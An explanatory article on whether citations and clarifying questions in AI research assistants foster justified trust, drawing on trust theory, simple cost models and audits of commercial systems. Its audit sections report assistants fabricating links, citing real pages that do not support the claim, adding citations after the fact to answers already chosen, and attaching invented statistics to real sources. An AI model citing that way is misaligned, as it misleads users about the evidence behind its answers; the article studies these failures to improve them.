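# Citations and clarifying questions in AI research assistants: do they build justified trust or false confidence?

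## What citations and clarifying questions do in an AI research assistant

An AI research assistant is a language-model system that searches for material and writes an answer or report from it. The simplest kind runs a web search and returns a few paragraphs with links. A "deep research" agent runs many searches over a longer time and returns a structured report. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all offer one. Citations and clarifying questions are common in these products. A citation is a link or reference that the assistant gives as the source of a claim. A clarifying question is one the assistant asks about the user's aims or preferences before it answers or starts work.

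OpenAI and Anthropic describe the purpose of citations slightly differently. On its help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises citations or source links "so you can verify the information". Anthropic, in *Use research on Claude*, offers "easy-to-check citations so you can trust Claude's findings". Readers may trust a claim because the link reassures them, but they have verified it only if they open the link and find the claim there.

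### From a vague question to a plan

NVIDIA's *Clarifier Agent* describes a software component that asks the user clarifying questions before research starts. Its sample dialogue concerns a report on the economic impact of renewable energy in the G7 countries. The agent asks whether the user means all G7 nations or specific ones, and the user picks Germany and Japan. It also asks whether the user cares about GDP, job creation or both, and the user wants both. The agent then proposes a title and three sections, on GDP, on jobs and on how the two countries compare. The user asks for another section on policy frameworks, and the research starts after the user approves the revised plan.

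NVIDIA's reason for all this is that deep research takes time and computing power, and a misread request wastes both. In ChatGPT, one model can ask the questions and another do the research. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes three steps: an intermediate model asks about preferences, goals or constraints; an intermediate model rewrites the request and the user's replies as a longer brief; and the research model works from that brief, sometimes for tens of minutes. OpenAI's sample instructions for the questioning model forbid it to do any research, so its questions can reflect gaps in the request but not gaps or conflicts in the evidence. NVIDIA's agent, by contrast, can run a web search before it asks.

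Users can usually get past this stage quickly. Microsoft marks the step as optional in its guide to Researcher, Copilot's research agent, and tells users they can answer the questions or just say "Go ahead". NVIDIA's agent stops asking after three turns by default, accepts "ok" or "y" as approval of a plan, and approves the plan by itself after ten rounds of feedback. Developers can switch the whole component off. *Deep Research API with the Agents SDK* (Alwell and Jain, 2025) presents a sample pipeline for OpenAI's developers in which one agent decides whether the request needs clarifying. If it does, a second agent asks two or three questions, and the code fills in "No preference" for any left unanswered.

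Editing the plan gives the user a different kind of control. ChatGPT proposes a plan that the user can change before the research begins, and the user can interrupt the research to refocus it or change which sources it may use. Gemini also drafts a plan, and Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* directs the user to "Edit plan" or "Start research", with no separate round of questions. Anthropic's help page describes neither step, only that the user asks and Claude starts researching.

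Developers disagree about whether research assistants should ask clarifying questions. In a newer version of its documentation, NVIDIA has the agent ask only when a request is "genuinely ambiguous", and leaves plan approval out of the component. Singh and Okcular (2025), in *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, go further and advise developers of web research tools to forbid clarifying questions and have the model cover every plausible reading of the request. Elsewhere in the guide, they suggest asking one to three questions or offering a few labelled interpretations as a remedy for overconfident answers to ambiguous requests.

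Benchmarks can measure how much clarifying questions improve a report. When a user answers one by choosing Germany and Japan, the choice sets the report's scope but doesn't affect whether its figure for German jobs will be right. Similarly, in NVIDIA's example, the user approves a plan with a title and some section headings before the agent has produced any findings to dispute.

### Searching, writing and citing

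Once the research starts, the user mostly waits. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes what happens next in unusual detail. A lead agent works out a strategy, saves its plan and creates subagents to research different parts of the question in parallel. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results and returns its findings to the lead agent, which combines them and decides whether to send out more searches. When the system has enough information, it passes everything to a separate CitationAgent, which goes through the documents and the report to work out where the citations belong.

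The reader gets a report with links in the text. In ChatGPT, the report comes with a list of the sources used and a history of the research activity. According to OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API*, each inline citation has metadata giving the position of the text it refers to, the source's title and its web address. OpenAI also tells developers to make these citations clearly visible and clickable.

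### How a citation comes about

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on systems that write text with evidence attached. Inline citations, the most common style, let a reader check an answer claim by claim. Systems can create these citations in quite different ways, but the resulting links look much the same.

In most of the research, the system retrieves documents first and the model then writes with them at hand, as a careful human writer would. Schreieder and colleagues put 58% of the methods that use outside sources in this group, counting research papers rather than products. Another 20% work from documents that the user supplies. Anthropic's *Citations*, a developer feature for such documents, splits a document into sentences, and each citation points to the exact sentences or pages behind a claim. Anthropic warns developers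 who extract data this way to check that every value has a citation, because the system does not guarantee one.

Other systems write a claim first and then search for sources. These make up 18% of the methods in the survey. Google offered an openly labelled version of this in Gemini. *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* (Google, 2024) describes a button that made Google Search look for web content similar to or different from each statement. Google cautioned that a link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response".

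A model can also produce a reference from memory, without searching. It has seen many references in training and can write a plausible one, with authors, title and year, whether or not the work exists. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists fabricated citations among the possible errors and advises users to visit links directly when accuracy matters.

Real products mix these methods. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that write text and citations together from systems that add citations in a second pass. In its comparison, which mostly used one small open model, the second pass generally covered more of the relevant sources, while citing during writing tended to favour precision. A system can also search before it writes and add citations afterwards, as Anthropic's research system does. Its links therefore lead to material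 it gathered for the question, but a later step matches passages to sentences.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also caused the model to make it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that supports this answer. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have had the answer from training and then picked a document that agreed. The output is identical in both cases. Citations that a model fits to an answer it already had are "post-rationalized", and they made up as much as 57% of the citations in the paper's experiment.

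Settling on an answer before looking for a document to cite hardly matters when the claim is undisputed, as with Berlin, and the document supports it. A reader who opens the link can confirm that the source exists and backs the claim, which is enough for many purposes. The order matters more on a disputed question, because a search for support tends to find it, and contrary documents then have little chance to change the answer. The shallow matching that Wallat and colleagues suspect can also produce plainly wrong citations. In their example, the model might cite a second document, about Berlin's nightlife, simply because the word "Berlin" appears in it. A reader can catch that mistake by opening the link, but can't detect a one-sided search that way.

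### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether citations and clarifying questions mislead people depends on what people do with the answer, and researchers distinguish trust from reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of AI advisors, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. With a research assistant, trust means believing that the assistant or its answer is reliable. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and reliance by recording whether they adopt the answer.

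People can rely on an AI system without fully trusting it. They also use it to save time or reduce their workload (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025), so someone in a hurry may adopt an answer they only half believe. Questionnaires about reliance are a weak substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), which leaves about 82% of the variation in following advice unexplained. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the AI.

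Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance avoids both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition of appropriate reliance in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the reliability of the answers. The idea comes from research on operators of industrial and workplace automation, who had to decide when to leave a task to the machine. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust counts as calibrated in that tradition when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The paper also observes that researchers measure calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy the system is and checking whether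 people's reliance changes with it.

More trust need not mean better calibration, as an example with invented numbers shows. An assistant gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. Without citations, a user adopts 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. In the second row of the table, citations raise both rates by ten percentage points. In the third, citations help the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

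| | Right answers adopted (of 70) | Wrong answers adopted (of 30) | All answers adopted | Good decisions (right adopted or wrong rejected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No citations | 42 | 9 | 51 | 63 |
| Citations that reassure | 49 | 12 | 61 | 67 |
| Citations that inform | 49 | 6 | 55 | 73 |

In the second row, the user adopts ten more answers than before and would probably report more trust if asked. But the gap between the adoption rates for right and wrong answers is still 30 points, so the user is no better at spotting errors and adopts three more of them. Good decisions still rise from 63 to 67, but only because most of the answers are right. An overall score can therefore improve even when the user's discernment does not. If 30 answers were right and 70 wrong, the same citations would lower good decisions from 67 to 63.

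*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real experiment with results close to the second row, though with written explanations instead of citations. Explanations raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

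Seeing citations, or answering a few clarifying questions before the work begins, may lead people to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. It may instead lead them to rely more on all answers, because the assistant looks careful and the report feels like their own.

Studies of citations and clarifying questions measure different things. Citation audits check whether the sources exist and support the claims, but they don't examine how users respond. Questionnaires measure trust, and votes between two answers measure preference. Click records measure how often people open a source, but usually don't include whether the answer was right. Benchmarks that compare reports written with and without clarifying questions measure the quality of the report, not the reader's judgment. To find out whether users' trust is justified, researchers have to know in advance which answers are wrong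 and measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately, as in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025).

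## Why these features might inform users or merely reassure them

A link beside a claim can encourage readers to check the claim by making that easier, but it can also discourage them by making the claim seem more reliable. The link could therefore lead people to check more or less often. Clarifying questions can also make an answer seem more reliable, but they don't make its facts easier to check.

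### Cheaper checks

The best case for citations as a safeguard is that they save effort. Someone who doubts an unsourced figure has to work out where to look, run a search and judge the results. With a link to the right page, they only have to read it. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this kind of effort against its benefits. In their framework, a person who engages with a task either does it alone or verifies the AI's prediction, perhaps with the help of an explanation. An explanation should reduce overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong answers, when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking much easier, but not when using it takes as much effort as doing the task. They suggest this could be why explanations had not reduced overreliance in earlier studies.

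The same reasoning applies to citations, and some links save much less effort than others. A link to a 200-page report spares the reader a search but leaves most of the reading. *VArify* (2026), a paper on a tool for verifying AI answers in food science, notes that citations can leave users with a lot of source material to review, and that people don't necessarily scrutinise evidence just because it is available. Citations to exact sentences, like those in Anthropic's developer feature, should reduce the effort much further.

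*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models mathematically how easier checking should affect a worker who receives a draft from an AI. The worker decides how many minutes to spend looking for errors and later bears the consequences of any they miss. Suppose the worker knows the AI's true error rate and chooses the amount of checking that minimizes the combined burden of checking and missed errors. A more accurate AI then saves the worker time, but the worker misses just as many errors because they check less. The number of missed errors falls only once the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. By contrast, making errors quicker to find immediately reduces the number missed. The exact result depends on an assumption about how fast errors turn up during a check. Lijo predicts that sources and other aids to verification will let fewer errors through and save time overall.

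### When a link stops someone from checking

A simpler model, with invented numbers, shows how a link might fail to do this. A user checks an answer when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss if the error stands, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss the user expects a check to prevent.

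Suppose a user thinks an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong (p = 0.10), a check has a 50% chance of catching the error (d = 0.5), and an uncaught error would do 100 units of harm (L = 100). The expected benefit of checking is then 5 units. Without a link, checking takes 6 units of effort, so the user doesn't check. A link reduces the effort to 2 units, so the user checks. But if the link also makes the answer look more reliable, and the user's estimate of p falls to 0.03, the expected benefit falls to 1.5 units and the user doesn't open the link.

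| | User's estimate of error | Value of a check | Cost of a check | Does the user check? | Actual expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No link | 10% | 5 | 6 | No | 10 |
| Link, same estimate | 10% | 5 | 2 | Yes | 7 |
| Link, lower estimate | 3% | 1.5 | 2 | No | 10 |

The last column assumes that 10% of the answers are actually wrong in every row, and that fixing an error adds no loss once the user finds it. In the second row, the user loses 2 to the check itself and another 5, on average, to errors it misses. In the third, the user is no better off than without the link, but expects to lose only 3.

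The lower estimate can be correct. If the assistant's cited answers are wrong only 3% of the time, the average loss is 3 for a user who skips the check and 3.5 for one who makes it. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a fall in checking alone that people have become careless. They also need to know how often the answers are wrong.

Higher stakes also make a check more valuable. If L doubles to 200, a check is worth 3 even to the user with the lower estimate, who then opens the link. The value of d depends on the kind of error, because opening a link will usually expose a fabricated citation but not a one-sided search. If d is 0.1 and p and L keep their original values, a check is worth 1, and even the low-effort check isn't worthwhile.

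Lijo's model illustrates how much time misplaced confidence can waste. In one scenario, an AI makes an error in 9% of drafts, finding an error takes five minutes on average, and each missed error wastes ten hours. A worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed errors are counted. A worker who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes.

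Lijo also had one AI check figures in briefs that another had drafted. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. This is only weak evidence about people, since the reviewer was a language model and its prompt stated the costs.

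A user who stops checking may also stay overconfident. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated users can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn the truth about the AI only when they verify, and unverified use gives them a noisier and overly favourable signal. The paper assumes this, but it seems reasonable for research reports, where an error may surface months later or never. The user whose estimate fell to 3% would then see little to suggest the true figure is 10%.

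### Trust as not checking

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier describes trust as letting others take care of something one cares about, with some discretion over how they do it. The person who trusts becomes vulnerable to harm that they haven't yet noticed. In *Trust* (1991), a pair of lectures, she adds that to trust someone with a matter is to see "no need, for a while, to check up" on them. If so, we would expect people who trust more to check less.

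Baier doesn't think this makes trust foolish. A builder may refuse to finish a job if the client watches and questions every move, and trying to check everything in life would take too much effort. But she thinks it is usually sensible to combine trust with some checks, such as arranging to phone a new babysitter during the evening. Similarly, someone using a research assistant could open the sources for the two or three figures that matter most and leave the rest unchecked.

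Baier's account of trust depends on the other party's good will, so it is awkward to apply to software. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that doesn't require good will. Climbers trust a rope in this sense when they stop questioning whether it will hold, and people can trust a search engine in the same way. But someone who crosses a muddy field full of gopher holes, testing the ground before each step, relies on the ground without trusting it.

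Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, apply this idea to medical AI and call it "trust as anti-monitoring". They consider trust justified if the person has good grounds to believe the system is reliable, and unjustified otherwise. A doctor could get such grounds by comparing the system's diagnoses with their own.

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, model a similar kind of earned trust. In their repeated games, a trusting player checks the partner's behaviour every round until the partner has cooperated often enough, and only occasionally after that. This saves effort, but another strategy exploits it by cooperating until checks become rare and then defecting. Here too, players check before they trust. A citation could instead make people check less from the first answer, before they have tested anything.

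*Data over dialogue* (2025) objects that this account can't separate trust from mere reliance, since a person may stop monitoring someone just because their behaviour is predictable. For research assistants, a bigger problem is that the account can become true by definition. If trust means not checking, no study could find that people who trust an assistant check its work as much as anyone else. Researchers can test whether people who trust an assistant check less only if they measure trust and checking separately.

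In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, and found practically no correlation between general trust in the chatbot's answers and double-checking before acting on them (r = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). About two-thirds said they double-check. The survey measured trust and double-checking with one question each and relied on self-reports, so it is evidence against a strong negative relationship but not a weak one. Under the worked model, the relationship might be weak across different people because their stakes and checking costs vary as well as their trust. A student who generally trusts a chatbot may still check it before handing in graded work. Baier's account is more likely to hold for one person facing similar stakes each time.

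### Sources as endorsements

If trust reduces checking, citations will have that effect only if they raise trust. People's confidence in an AI can rise without any improvement in its answers. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a paper on agents that carry out multi-step tasks, warns that optimistic benchmark results can lead users to over-trust an agent and check it less, or stop checking.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) uses social proof to explain the appeal of citations. Social proof is the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principle that people are more likely to do something when they see others doing it. On this view, a citation suggests that some source endorses the answer. Ding and colleagues combined this idea with Baier's in an experiment on stated trust. They also argue that an answer seems more trustworthy when users can check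 it, whether or not they do.

A citation is a weak endorsement of an answer, because whoever wrote the cited page has usually never seen the answer. The assistant chose the page, possibly after deciding what to write. A link to a national statistics office can still justify some extra confidence if the assistant's links usually support its claims, but readers can't tell how often they do by looking at the link.

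If citations reassure people mainly through social proof, an invalid citation should reassure them about as much as a valid one, as long as it looks plausible at a glance. Five links should reassure them more than one link would, since more sources seem to agree. Other displays of evidence may work similarly. *VArify* cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs could over-trust wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualizations.

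### The feeling of being understood

Clarifying questions involve no outside source, so social proof can't explain why they would reassure anyone, but a theory of conversation might. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people establish that they have understood one another, a process they call grounding. Speakers need only a shared belief that they have understood each other well enough "for current purposes".

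In one of their examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She checks that she heard the question correctly, then answers no. Because her answer fits the question, Alan has good evidence that she understood it. An answer that doesn't fit reveals a misunderstanding, as when a woman asks Chico Marx where she can get a hold of him and he replies that he is very ticklish. Once an answer fits, people usually move on, because they try to keep their joint effort low.

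An exchange with a research assistant can follow the same pattern. In NVIDIA's example, the user shows that they understood the question by choosing Germany and Japan, and the plan that follows is evidence that the agent registered the choice. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Is That Clear?* that this impression of understanding can extend beyond the preferences discussed, so that the user sees less need to scrutinise the rest of the answer. They tested this idea in an experiment on everyday decisions.

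But the assistant can understand a request perfectly and still get the answer wrong. Suppose Barbara's husband bought a car that morning without telling her. She and Alan have understood each other, but her "no" is still false. A report's figure for German jobs can be wrong in the same way. The conversation beforehand would have been the same whether the figure was right or wrong, so it gives the user no evidence that the figure is right.

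Clarifying questions can prevent errors that come from misreading the request. Suppose 10% of reports are wrong for the user's purposes, 4% because the assistant misread the request and 6% because it got the facts wrong. Questions that prevent every misreading cut the total to 6%. With d = 0.5, L = 100 and c = 2, a check is then worth 3, which is more than c, so the user should still check. But if feeling understood lowers the user's estimate of the error rate to 3%, a check seems worth only 1.5, and the user will skip it. The remaining errors are all factual, so the questions could not have prevented them.

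Zheng and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that questions draw attention to the topics they mention. A user who has just asked for a section on jobs might read it more closely, but that would help them catch errors only if the errors were in that section.

### What each theory predicts

A link can both make an answer easier to check and make the user think an error is less likely, so these theories can all be partly right. Invalid citations are the most useful way to test which explanation matters most. If it is easier checking, users should open bad links and lose confidence in the answer, but if it is social proof, bad links should do little harm to trust.

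In the table, a citation is valid if its source exists and supports the claim. Validity doesn't establish whether the claim is true, since a source can be wrong and an assistant can attach an invalid citation to a correct answer.

| Theory | Valid citations | Invalid citations | Clarifying questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper checking | People open more sources and find support for the claims | People open the sources, notice the problem and doubt the claims | No change in factual checking |
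| Trust as not checking | People who trust the answer more open fewer sources | People who trust the answer more are likelier to miss the problem | People check less if the questions raise their trust |
| Social proof | Trust rises even if nobody opens the sources | Trust rises about as much, if the links look plausible | No clear prediction |
| Grounding | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | People feel understood and scrutinise the answer less, or look harder at the topics the questions raised |

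## Audits of whether AI citations exist and support the claims

A citation can fail in four ways. The source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may be unreliable. Or the assistant may have got the claim elsewhere and added the citation afterwards. Researchers test for these failures separately, and a citation that passes one test can still fail another.

### Does the source exist?

Existence is the easiest of the four to check by machine, so the audits of it are the largest. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked every link in the reports that ten systems had written for DeepResearch Bench, a public set of 100 research tasks. A program requested each linked page and, if it failed to load, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The researchers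 counted the link as stale if the archive had a copy, because the page had once existed, and as fabricated if it had none.

By this test, the ten systems fabricated between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links. The systems, all from 2024 or 2025, were versions of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, plus the deep research agents of Google and OpenAI. The abstract gives 53,090 links for the ten systems, but the counts listed for them add up to 23,269. The larger number apparently covers the whole benchmark, including 13 systems that the researchers left out.

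The test can be wrong in both directions. A real page that went offline before anyone archived it counts as fabricated, and an invented address can pass as live because some websites return an ordinary page for any address. Many academic publishers also block automated requests. Rao and colleagues treated those links as live and later opened a sample of them in a real browser. Most of these also led to a paywall or a block, which shows that the publisher's site was running but not that the page existed. The researchers call their rates lower bounds, which seems too strong because gaps in the archive push the rates up.

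Together, the two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models, which run a quick web search before they answer. I would not conclude that deep research generally increases fabrication, because only Google's agent fabricated a larger share of links than the same company's search model. Google's agent fabricated 13.3% of its links, compared with 4.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search, and it supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' links. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, compared with 8.8% for GPT-4o with search. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may let its agent cite only pages it has visited, but they had no way to check.

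The difference matters to readers because these reports contain so many links. Google's agent averaged 113 links per report, so about 15 would be dead and have no archived copy. For OpenAI's agent, the number would be one or two out of 41.

Models that returned more links did not have more reliable ones. Rao and colleagues also put expert-written questions from 32 fields to three newer models and collected 168,021 links. GPT-5.1 returned 46 links per question, of which 8.5% failed to load. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 28, with 9.4% failing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 11, with 4.2% failing. Three models are too few to establish a trend. For GPT-5.1 and Claude, the links came from the part of the response that records search results, which can include pages the answer never cited. Failure rates also varied by field, with Claude's ranging from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

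Models that cite from memory do much worse. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Good search tools can almost eliminate fabrication. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave three publicly downloadable models (DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1) unsolved biomedical questions and ten searchable databases. Of the 4,863 identifiers they cited, such as PubMed's numbers for papers, about 35 (0.7%) did not exist. GLM-5.1 was the exception. It fabricated about 15% of its identifiers, mostly clinical trial numbers that it supplied from memory.

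Jeong's first count of fabricated citations was more than ten times too high because it counted temporarily refused database requests as missing records. The same mistake can occur in audits of web links.

### Fixing broken links

Broken links are also the easiest fault to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program that checks whether a link works and looks it up in the Wayback Machine. They let three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

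These figures may be slightly too favorable. The paper's table of outcomes still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably fabricated, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 0.6%. The program also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, though most of a sample were live or behind a block. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the checker but kept proposing links the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken.

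The experiment measured only whether the links worked. If a model replaces a dead link with a live page on the same topic, the checker will pass the new link even if the page doesn't contain the claim. Alternatively, allowing an assistant to cite only pages it has opened should prevent invented addresses altogether, but the assistant could still misreport what the pages say.

### Does the source support the claim?

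AI systems can cite real sources that are irrelevant to the topic. *BizSage* (2026), a paper that compares its own research agent with others, found that one rival system fabricated only five references across twenty reports, but about 40% of its real references came from unrelated fields.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as research agents and tested each citation in three steps. A program checked whether the cited page loaded. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's specific facts. The table shows five of the models.

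| Model | Page loads | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links always worked and nearly always led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim less than half the time. A reader who only glanced at the source would miss most of these faults.

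The true rates may be somewhat better than this. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover, and counted uncertain cases as failures. They describe a pool of 130 questions, but the share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per model.

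Other audits give very different numbers. Rao and colleagues report that systems on DeepResearch Bench scored 78% to 94% on FACT, the benchmark's measure of how often a cited page supports the claim. They also report that the best system on DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of deep research across several fields, scored 65% for citation quality. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences written by four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity.

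Some of this spread comes from differences in what researchers count. According to Rao and colleagues, the benchmark's measure assumes that the cited pages are retrievable. If the calculation excludes fabricated links, a system with 10% fabricated links and 90% support among the rest would score 90%, although only 81% of its citations are sound. Citation precision covers only the citations present, whereas citation recall covers every claim that needs one and counts a missing citation as a failure. One study put NVIDIA's AI-Q at 87.6% precision and 64.5% recall. Percentages from different audits may therefore not be comparable, and a product's "citation accuracy" is hard to interpret without a definition.

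Search can easily return a page that is on topic but doesn't support the claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, explain that many retrieval systems look for text with a similar meaning. A search for the claim that treatment X reduces symptom Y will bring up papers that mention both, including papers that found no effect.

Longer searches may make citations less reliable. In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150. The share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The shares of links that worked and that were on topic stayed above 92%. The researchers suspect that the models mix up their sources as material accumulates. They tested only two models, in their own setup, and commercial products may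 handle long searches better. If the result does hold for those products, the longest reports with the most sources would need the most checking.

### Real papers, wrong claims

In Jeong's biomedical audit, models rarely invented identifiers, but 15.9% of the real papers they cited did not support the claim, 46.7% supported it only in part, and 37.4% supported it fully. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure of about 91% for the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine and named the right trial in its text, but the identifier it cited belonged to an ophthalmology paper that never mentions a vaccine.

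The 15.9% figure depends on which model judged the citations. It comes from GLM-5.1, which was also one of the audited models, although it rated its own citations the worst. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the figure was 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support deeper in a paper, but a recheck of 149 citations using the full text gave 16.1%. A few human checkers who were not medical experts flagged fewer citations than the AI judges did. Experts have not yet checked the results, so a reasonable estimate for now is roughly one in ten to one in six.

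The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the audit *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists, rather than language models, rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. This category covers claims that the cited source doesn't support, as well as answers with no sources and claims about sources that nobody could verify.

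Gemini accounts for much of the total. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, an average of 18% for those three. Gemini's problem was often that it named a source without linking to it. The broadcasters have a stake in the result because they want AI companies to link to their work more prominently. The prompts told the assistants to use each broadcaster's own material where possible, so the answers may differ from what people normally get.

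The EBU and its members wanted to repeat the research regularly, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from DW, the German broadcaster that took part. But *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026) still cited the 2025 results, which describe assistants that are now well over a year old. The academic audits of whether citations support the claims are more recent, but the newest models they tested came out in the first half of 2026. Current models may do better or worse than those tested.

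### Where the errors start

A deep research report passes through several agents, and any of them can lose or distort a citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced these errors in three open-source systems: AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, searcher agents extract or summarise material from web pages, researcher agents turn it into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

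The method uses a language model to compare what each agent wrote with what that agent received. An agent may add something its inputs don't support, rely on a claim that arrived without a citation, or drop some or all of the citations a claim needs. To trace a fault in the final report, the method works backwards from the orchestrator until it reaches an agent that made a mistake. On a test of 50 sentences, the model chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time.

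Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the faults in the final reports started with the orchestrator, even though it made mistakes in 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the researcher agents. One reason is that many of the researcher agents' notes never reach the report. The method may also exaggerate the orchestrator's share, because it traces each fault backward and stops at the first mistake it finds, so it can miss an earlier one.

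About 30% of the orchestrator's faults in AI-Q were invented content, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, tended instead to attach a made-up statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. That would mislead a reader much more than a missing link.

Agents were most reliable when they worked from one document at a time. AI-Q's searchers made mistakes in 4% of the snippets they copied from single pages, but in 62% of the sentences they wrote to summarise several pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes. In a separate test, they told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised AI-Q's citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% on a larger set of 50 questions, a promising but uncertain gain given standard errors of three to four points.

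### Making each claim easier to audit

Hirsch and colleagues could trace the errors because they had logs of everything that passed between the agents, but readers usually have only the report. Rasheed and colleagues argue that as reports become easier to produce, auditing them becomes the bottleneck, and they propose "claim-level auditability" as a goal for developers. Each important claim would link to the specific evidence behind it, and the system would keep a searchable record of how claims and evidence relate, including where they conflict.

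They suggest measuring how much of a report has such links, whether the links are sound, how openly the report shows contradictions and how much effort an audit takes. Measuring how openly it shows contradictions would help because a report based on a one-sided search could get full marks in audits that check only whether citations exist and support the claims.

### Is the source itself reliable?

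A source can fully support a claim but be too unreliable to justify believing it. Reliability is harder to score than whether a source exists or supports the claim because it depends on judgment, and there is less evidence about it.

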